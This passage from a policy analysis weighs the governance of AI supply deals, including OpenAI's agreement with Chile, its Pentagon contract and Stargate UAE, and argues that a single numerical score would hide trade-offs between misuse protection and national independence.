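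The dispute over secrecy is also evidence for the first test. Within a day of the signing, opposition legislators demanded the text. Guzmán's *Contraloría oficia a Ximena Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI* reports that Chile's comptroller, who reviews the legality of government acts, then gave the ministry ten working days to supply information. One question is whether the minister had the authority to sign. The outcome will show more about Chile's accountability than the fact that the comptroller's office exists.

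For the Pentagon contract, the deciding criteria are verification and exit, which are linked. OpenAI says its cloud arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI is independent of the Pentagon, but it earns money from the contract and would have to confront a valuable customer over any breach. Its July principles set a higher standard for risky deployments, with oversight by officials who have the authority, expertise and access to do the job, but the contract clauses it has published do not name any such officials.

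The July principles apply to OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, as OpenAI confirmed when it released them, but it did not announce that it had written them into the contract. If the Pentagon monitored foreign students in the United States, OpenAI might be breaking its principles by continuing to help, even though the Pentagon might be within the terms it signed. To stop helping, OpenAI would have to take the kind of stand that led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The contract passes the first test better than Stargate UAE does, but its safeguards depend too much on OpenAI's willingness to risk the same designation. Giving auditors who answer to Congress access to the usage records would improve the verdict more than another promise from OpenAI would.

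OpenAI justified the contract by pointing to potential adversaries who are "increasingly integrating AI technologies into their systems". A Chinese general asking for a larger budget could point to OpenAI's contract in the same way. Whether any has done so is unknown.

### Where the tests conflict

A supplier that closely controls a service can limit misuse, but that control also makes customers more dependent on it. The arrangement that lets OpenAI block forbidden uses at the Pentagon would also let it cut off a foreign health ministry, by its own choice or on Washington's orders. Giving the ministry its own copy of the model would remove that danger, but then nobody outside the country could stop the ministry from giving the model to the secret police.

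The UN principles cover both concerns. Under them, companies should keep and use leverage over abusive customers, but states should also preserve their freedom to make policy. The best balance depends on the first test. A country can reasonably demand more independence from its supplier if courts and journalists can expose misuse. Otherwise, outside control, even by a foreign company, may be the only protection its residents have.

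The parties can reduce the conflict by separating the power to inspect how the service is used from the power to shut it off. An independent monitor could read usage records without being able to stop the service. The contract could let OpenAI suspend a police account at once but require a year's notice before it closed a hospital's. This arrangement would not bind the US government, and it works only if the police do not use the hospital's account, which the monitor would also have to check.

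Other tests also conflict. An expiry date stops an emergency permission from becoming permanent, but gives the supplier a chance to raise its price when a hospital needs to renew. Publishing a contract helps voters, but including exactly how its misuse filters work would help people evade them. Giving every affected country a vote could delay an urgent security fix. Ovadya and colleagues acknowledge that democratic processes can be very slow but think better design can speed them up. Until then, countries could vote on general rules in advance and leave urgent repairs to the operator.

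### Why a single score would mislead

A government might want to turn the eight answers into one number, as a procurement office does with bids. Suppose it scores two deals from 0 to 10 on just two of the tests, with invented results:

| | Protection against misuse | Independence from one government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier runs the model | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Buyer runs its own copy | 1 | 9 | 10 |

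The totals are equal, but the deals suit very different countries. A dissident under an autocrat would be safer with the first deal, and a democracy with strong courts might well prefer the second. If the tests were weighted, the ranking would depend entirely on a weight that somebody chose, and a published total would not show that choice. If protection against misuse has weight *w* and independence has weight 1 − *w*, the first deal scores 1 + 8*w* and the second scores 9 − 8*w*, so the first ranks higher whenever *w* is above one half.

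Secret terms also make a deal hard to score. Suppose each of the eight tests is worth up to 2 points, and a deal earns a total of 5 points on five tests while its terms on the other three are secret. Its full score could be from 5 to 11. Scoring the secret terms as zero would treat missing information as proof of failure. Giving them 1 point each would bring the total to 8 and reward a company for hiding clauses that would have scored zero.

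A total also lets strengths in one area make up for failures in another. If the partners in Stargate UAE published every contract and set an end date, the project could gain 4 points without making anyone in Abu Dhabi safer from surveillance. It would be better to set requirements for some combinations of results. For example, if the partner is not accountable to its public, a deal with its security agencies should require independent verification, however well the deal scores on the other tests.

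The table is most useful when a government also fills one in for its realistic alternative. Chile, for example, could have invited several companies to bid to train its civil servants. A tender would probably have made the terms more public and given no company a head start, but Chile might have had to pay for the first phase, which OpenAI is providing free.
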